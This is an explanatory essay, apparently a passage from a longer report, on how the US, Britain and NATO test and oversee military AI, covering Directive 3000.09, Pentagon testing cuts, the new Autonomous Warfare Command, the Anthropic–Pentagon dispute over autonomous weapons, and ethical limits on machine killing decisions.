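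*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for this work had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The auditors also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). Ten selected projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 378, and a project could test its software well without using the official vocabulary. But if nobody monitors the outputs of planning software, it could get worse without anyone noticing.

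Some functions have stricter rules. Software that flies a military aircraft, such as Auto GCAS, has to satisfy engineers who certify that the aircraft is safe to fly. Planning tools have no equivalent certification, so the decision to rely on one seems to rest mainly with the office that buys it and the commander whose staff use it.

### Has the directive changed?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It also requires testing for all AI in national security, including software that isn't part of a weapon, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. They need to publish those methods only "where appropriate".

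A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to warn against a hasty revision. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by recommendations from decision-support software. The update was still pending in late July, and no replacement appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to the rules.

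### Who checks the tests?

Three Pentagon offices share responsibility for testing AI in weapons. The under secretary for research oversees tests during development, the Chief Digital and AI Office issues guidance on testing AI, and the operational test office, DOT&E, judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In 2025 the Pentagon moved the AI office under the under secretary for research. One of the AI office's leaders told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets it move much more quickly. But one official now promotes new technology, supervises the AI office and oversees tests during development, so DOT&E's independence matters more than before.

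Hegseth ordered large cuts to DOT&E in May 2025. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had risen to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, but the average load rose from about three programmes per post to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee kinds of weapon they had no expertise in, and that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

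The weapons that the Pentagon buys fastest get the least independent oversight. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing whichever route a weapon takes, but for most of these fast-track programmes the service that wants the weapon is also the main judge of whether it passed.

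GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and smaller offices are not always worse. In December 2025, GAO recommended that weapons testers copy leading companies, which test a product repeatedly while they develop it. This could make testing better and faster, but someone still has to examine the results of each round.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command will have "service-like authorities", and that decisions and money will move closer to front-line units. The Pentagon aims to establish it by 1 October 2027. A 30 November memo set a 7 January deadline for nominating its commander. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary can delegate existing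 powers instead, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Neither the announcement nor the reported contents of the memo mention testing or Directive 3000.09, so the command has not yet changed who approves a weapon, though it could later. The directive already lets one combatant command, Special Operations Command, develop and test weapons and submit them for senior review, as the services do. If the new command got the same powers, one four-star officer would be responsible for buying autonomous weapons, testing them and preparing units to fight with them. Engineers would hear about failures sooner, but an officer whose mission is to adopt drones quickly would have less reason to delay a weapon that did badly in a test.

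### British and NATO rules

Britain's main rule on military AI is a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Unlike Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons, it applies to AI throughout the armed forces, including planning tools. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as vague as the American one.

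In 2021, NATO members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under the reliability principle, which closely resembles the Pentagon's, AI systems should have well-defined uses and be tested throughout their lives. NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so each country applies the principles itself.

None of these British, NATO or American policies sets a general numerical threshold for reliability. Civil aviation regulators do set one for failures that could destroy an airliner. They can do so partly because airliners do much the same job and nobody is trying to make their software fail. A military could still set thresholds for individual functions, such as the share of engine faults that a detector may miss. Britain's broader coverage seems the better model for planning and decision support, but a named officer can't add much without test results to review.

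### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in public about whether a function was ready to be delegated. Anthropic's model Claude was already part of Maven. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered companies supplying AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon then took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

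In a public statement in late February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he said such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models' reliability. The Pentagon did not publicly argue that the models were reliable enough. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement and was only asking to use the model for all lawful purposes.

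The two sides therefore disagreed more about who may decide when the technology is ready than about the technology itself. The Pentagon could argue that it already has a review process for autonomous weapons, and that an elected government should make this decision instead of a company. A supplier that can withdraw a function during a war is also a military risk. NSPM-11 now requires contracts or other measures to prevent such withdrawals. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, cited in an article from Fudan University, links this clause to the dispute.

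Anthropic could answer that the developer knows its model's failures best, and that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own review. The company's restriction matters most if that review fails, because a working review would reject an unreliable model anyway, and the restriction would then hinder the military little.

Neither side published an error rate for the function in dispute. Amodei's claim fits what tests had shown about overconfidence and uneven performance, but it was about the models of February 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since, and settling the question for them would take tests of target selection under realistic deception rather than general benchmarks.

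### Faster fielding or proof first?

Officials present speed as a matter of survival. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports. CSIS adds that Russia learns from every engagement in which it uses autonomous drones, so a rival that only deliberates will fall behind. (CSIS also writes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from end to end, so Russia's lead may be smaller than this implies.)

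Delay can lead to deaths even when no rival is involved. Testing of Auto GCAS ended in 2010, but the system didn't enter service until 2014. If it saved 12 pilots in its first ten years, then at the same rate it would have saved about five more during those four years, though part of that time was probably needed for production and installation. The case supports faster fielding only for functions that have already passed their tests, as Auto GCAS had.

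Gallego argues for caution on military grounds. Accidents could kill American troops or civilians in allied countries, and those countries might then close their bases to American forces. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan provide evidence both for and against fielding a system before it tests well. In October 2001, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reported that the Predator was not operationally effective or suitable. The Air Force was already flying it over Afghanistan, and commanders soon wanted far more of them. Waiting for a better test result would have deprived troops of a useful aircraft. But about a third of the Predators bought by 2009 had been lost in serious accidents, and the Air Force learned little about jamming from years of flying them where no enemy could challenge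 them.

Iraq's security forces spent tens of millions of dollars on the ADE 651, a hand-held "bomb detector" with no working parts, and used it at checkpoints for years. A British court jailed its seller for fraud in 2013. Years of use had not exposed the fraud, because bombs are rare, and when one gets through, nobody may know which checkpoint it passed. A simple blind test with hidden explosives would have shown within a day that the device did not work.

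Testing is also useless if nobody acts on the results, as the Army showed by sending Patriot to Iraq with a known identification problem.

Learning in use therefore works when failures are visible, when they destroy equipment instead of killing people, and when engineers hear about them. Crashed drones met those conditions much better than missed bombs did. By the same reasoning, a military could start using a fault detector early to advise technicians, because they find out whether the part was broken. It should demand much more proof before letting software select targets, because many wrong selections would never be discovered. CSIS's proposal is closer to this approach than its language about caution suggests, since it recommends gaining experience in exercises that the military controls and systematically evaluating where the software fails.

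### Limits that do not depend on reliability

Some people would keep certain decisions with humans even if machines never made a mistake. Directive 3000.09 sets no such limit, and Breaking Defense reported when it was released that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of countries and organisations want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons on ethical grounds. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

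Some ethical objections to autonomous weapons depend on reliability. Better engineering could answer the objection that the weapons are unpredictable, but even perfect engineering would not answer the argument from dignity, which holds that a person should die in war only by the decision of someone who can understand what killing means and could choose mercy. Critics reply that a soldier killed by long-range artillery receives no such consideration either. They add that if software made fewer wrongful attacks than people do, keeping people in charge would put the principle ahead of civilian lives.

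According to the argument from responsibility, someone must answer for each killing, and a machine can't. NSPM-11 keeps commanders at every level accountable for lawful use of AI. That works well if a commander knowingly deploys a bad system, but less well if a well-tested system does something nobody could have foreseen. Punishing the commander would then be unfair, and punishing nobody would leave no one answerable to the victims. Reliable machines would make such cases rarer but wouldn't eliminate them.

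These arguments would rule out letting a machine decide to kill, but not letting it block a strike. Suppose people wrongly approve strikes on 2 in 100 of the civilian sites they review, and software fails to block strikes on 1 in 100. If every strike needs a person's approval and the software can block it, and their errors are independent, only 2 in 10,000 of those sites would be attacked. Errors from an outdated database that both rely on would still get through, and the software would sometimes block lawful strikes. But a military could gain much of the software's accuracy this way without letting it decide whom to kill.

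Governments have come closest to agreeing on such a limit for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Part of the reason is that nobody can run realistic trials of a nuclear war to test whether a machine is reliable. But even a machine that passed such trials would have no authority to decide for a country that the war was worth fighting.
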